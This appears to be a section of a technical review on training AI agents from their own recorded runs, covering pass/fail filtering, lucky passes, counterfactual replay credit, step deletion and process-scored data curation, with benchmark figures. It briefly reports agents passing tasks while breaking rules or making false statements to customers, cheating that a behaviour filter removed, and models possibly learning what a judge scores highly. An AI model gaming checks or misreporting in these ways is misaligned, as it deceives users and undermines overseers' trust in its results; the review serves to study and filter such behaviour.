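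Lessons from successes can be valuable even when the agent doesn't succeed reliably. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned five recorded runs of a task into a written guide and gave it to agents attempting the same task. They tested GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks for which they had collected both successes and failures. It succeeded 59% of the time without a guide, 75% with a guide based on five successes, and 52% with one based on five failures. A guide can help an agent repeat a good choice it had made only some of the time.

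### Training sets filtered by pass or fail

Training on successful runs can have the same benefit. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which a model attempts each task several times and developers train a model to imitate the runs that pass. For *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three scaffolds. The developers kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test, about a quarter of all runs, and called them high-quality.

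The agent from section 6 that chooses between two software repairs shows what such a filter does. In 10% of runs it makes a thorough fix, which works 90% of the time, and in the rest it makes a quick patch, which works 40% of the time. In 100 runs, 9 thorough fixes and 36 patches pass, so thorough fixes make up 20% of the training set, twice their original share. A model that imitates this mixture will succeed 50% of the time instead of 45%, and another round of filtering and training would raise that to 58%.

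The filter thus favours better methods, but slowly, and 80% of the first training set still consists of patches. That set leaves out the 54 patches that failed, which would have shown how unreliable patching is. If a developer has only two or three runs of each task, the only success to imitate may also be a lucky one. If the luck came from the environment, such as a colleague who happened to know a file's name, imitating the run won't reproduce it.

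Estimates of how many weak runs pass such a filter depend on the definition of weak. Sahoo and colleagues classed 10.7% of passing software repairs as Lucky Passes. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether agents can trace faults in data to their causes, found that 27% to 33% of correct runs weren't properly grounded in the evidence. This share, which is what matters for the training set, stayed at roughly 30% as models improved. *DataTrace* also warns that a pass-only filter lets in more of these runs as models improve. They rose from 5.0% of all runs for GPT-4o-mini to 26.7% for GPT-5, but mainly because GPT-5 passes more often.

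A stricter filter removes few runs if the checker already fails those that break the rules. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), only 11 of 341 passing runs on airline tasks from τ²-bench broke an encoded rule, because a forbidden change to the database usually makes the run fail. Cao and colleagues found much higher rates of corrupt success on the original τ-bench, but they also counted false statements to customers. On AgentDojo, another benchmark for agents that use tools, 71 of 570 passing runs broke a rule.

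Filtering by result also discards good work. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes in 20 failed runs read by hand. The paper's method uses a language model to mark the individual steps worth learning from. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, adds that discarding failures can remove the examples an agent needs to learn to diagnose and recover from errors.

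### Crediting a step by trying another

Reinforcement learning uses failures as well as successes. In GRPO, a common method, the agent attempts the same task several times. In the simplest version, every step of a run gets the same credit, which is the run's result minus the group's average. The bad steps in a lucky success therefore get as much credit as the good ones. But those steps lose credit when they lead to failure in other runs, so the errors cancel over enough runs.

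*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* tries to identify the important steps sooner. During training, it picks up to four steps in each run, favouring those where the model was uncertain and those that edit files. It replays the run once from each chosen step, with a different action. The credit for the original action is

credit = result of the original run − result of the alternative run

The table applies both methods to the agent that chooses between repairs, using its true average of 45% as the group's average.

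| Choice | GRPO credit when the run passes | Average replay credit when the run passes | Average GRPO credit, all runs | Average replay credit, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough fix | +0.55 | +0.60 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
| Quick patch | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

When a patch passes, it earns little credit, because the thorough fix would usually have passed too. That credit is never negative, because the thorough fix can't do better than passing. The average is negative because of the patches that failed.

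The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with each method and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Replay raised the share of tasks solved from 36.4% to 41.7%, but used 321 GPU-hours instead of 188. When they trained the model with GRPO for as long as with replay on the same machine, it solved 36.7% of tasks. Replay also made the model more consistent, raising its pass^8 from 18.7% to 23.9%.

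A control experiment suggests that the way replay assigns credit matters. With a smaller budget of 48 GPU-hours, GRPO scored 33.3%. Using the alternative runs only to replace original runs that did worse raised the score to 34.4%, while using them to assign credit raised it to 36.2%. In a separate test with the same budget, replay lost its advantage when restoring and continuing runs took four times as much GPU time.

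### Why one pair of runs is noisy

With pass/fail results, the score of one original run minus the score of one alternative can only be −1, 0 or +1. Suppose the original action leads to success 60% of the time and the alternative 50%, so the true difference is 0.10. A single pair gives +1 in 30% of cases, 0 in 50% and −1 in 20%. The standard deviation is 0.70, seven times the true difference, and reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take 49 pairs.

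This noise remains even when the environment is restored perfectly, because the agent's later choices are still random. One alternative run is therefore weak evidence about any particular step, even if the method works well overall. Training can tolerate a lot of this noise because it averages over thousands of runs. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* shows that its credit estimates are less noisy than GRPO's only if the original and alternative runs tend strongly enough to succeed or fail together.

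### Deleting a step

In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test which steps a successful run needed. They delete a step, along with any later steps that are impossible without it, and repeat the remaining actions. If the task still succeeds, they label the deleted steps redundant. They use these labels to train a small model to recognise redundant steps, reward the agent for avoiding them, and add shortened runs to its training set.

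The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | Best other training method | TrajEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 78.1% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 58.3% | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 87.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
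| 7B, WebShop | 65.9% | 76.0% | 82.0% |

Successful runs on ALFWorld also became shorter, falling from 11.3 steps with GRPO to 7.9 with TrajEvolve. Deleting steps accounts for only part of the gains, because TrajEvolve also corrects badly formatted actions and lets the agent retry from the point where a failed run went wrong.

Checking whether a run still succeeds after a step is deleted can identify wasted steps, but it doesn't detect lucky guesses. If an agent correctly guesses which cupboard holds a cup, deleting that step makes the run fail, so the guess counts as necessary. If an agent instead searches two empty cupboards before finding the cup in a third, deleting the first two visits leaves a run that goes straight to the right cupboard, which could make a careful search look like a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues always keep steps that only gather information, such as examining an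 object, but they allow movement steps to be deleted.

### Whether removing lucky runs helps

There is little direct evidence that removing lucky successes from a training set produces a better agent. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for agents that use tools in *ClawTrack*. They collected about 20,000 runs and had a language model score each step for its relevance to the goal, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. Models trained on the 5,000 passing runs with the best process scores beat models trained on 5,000 random passing runs by 10, 16 and 19 percentage points in pass@3 at three model sizes.

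These gains are large, but they may have little to do with luck. Picking the best runs is different from removing the lucky ones, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether the rejected runs would have succeeded again. ClawTrack also normally requires a good process score for a pass, so the trained models may have improved partly by learning what its judge scores highly. To show that the models had become less dependent on luck, an improvement in pass^3 would also be better evidence than one in pass@3.

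*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) found much less benefit. Han scored passing software repairs on efficiency (few repeated errors and few steps) and style (varied actions that made use of earlier results), weighted equally. Han then trained models on selected runs and measured how well they predicted the text of other runs. With 500 training runs, choosing the highest-scoring passes was not significantly better than choosing passes at random. With 2,000, it gave a prediction error 3.6% lower than choosing runs at random regardless of result, but Han had picked the test runs for high scores on the same scale. On a nearly random set of test runs, the two models had almost the same error (0.3943 and 0.3939).

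*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learn to train small language models. An agent scored 26.1 when its training runs were filtered by result, 30.7 when they were filtered by behaviour, and 53.3 when they had to pass both filters. More than half of the gain over either single filter came from one of the four benchmarks. The behaviour filter removed cheating and known mistakes, such as failing to submit a final model, so the experiment is better evidence about loopholes and bad habits than about luck.

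Removing a few lucky runs from training data may not matter much when even failed runs do limited harm. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), removing all the failed runs from one training set raised the score from 56.0 to 56.4, and from 53.2 to 55.4 on a set of harder tasks. Both gains are within the reported spread of two to three points.

The most direct attempt to stop rewarding luck used mathematics and programming problems, which the model worked on without tools. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) cut off the last 10% of a model's reasoning, had the model finish it again eight times, and replaced the original reward with the average result. When the model had reached the right answer to a hard problem after unusually short reasoning, the new endings were right only about 74% of the time, so some of the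 original successes were probably guesses.

With this change, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 95.4% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 91.5% for ordinary GRPO. A second model, Qwen3-30B, improved less, from 89.0% to 90.0%. Two new endings per answer were enough for most of Nemotron's gain (94.6%), and sixteen did no better than eight. The method also gives credit to sound reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and replaces that answer with a correct one when the reasoning scores well. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from withholding rewards for lucky guesses.
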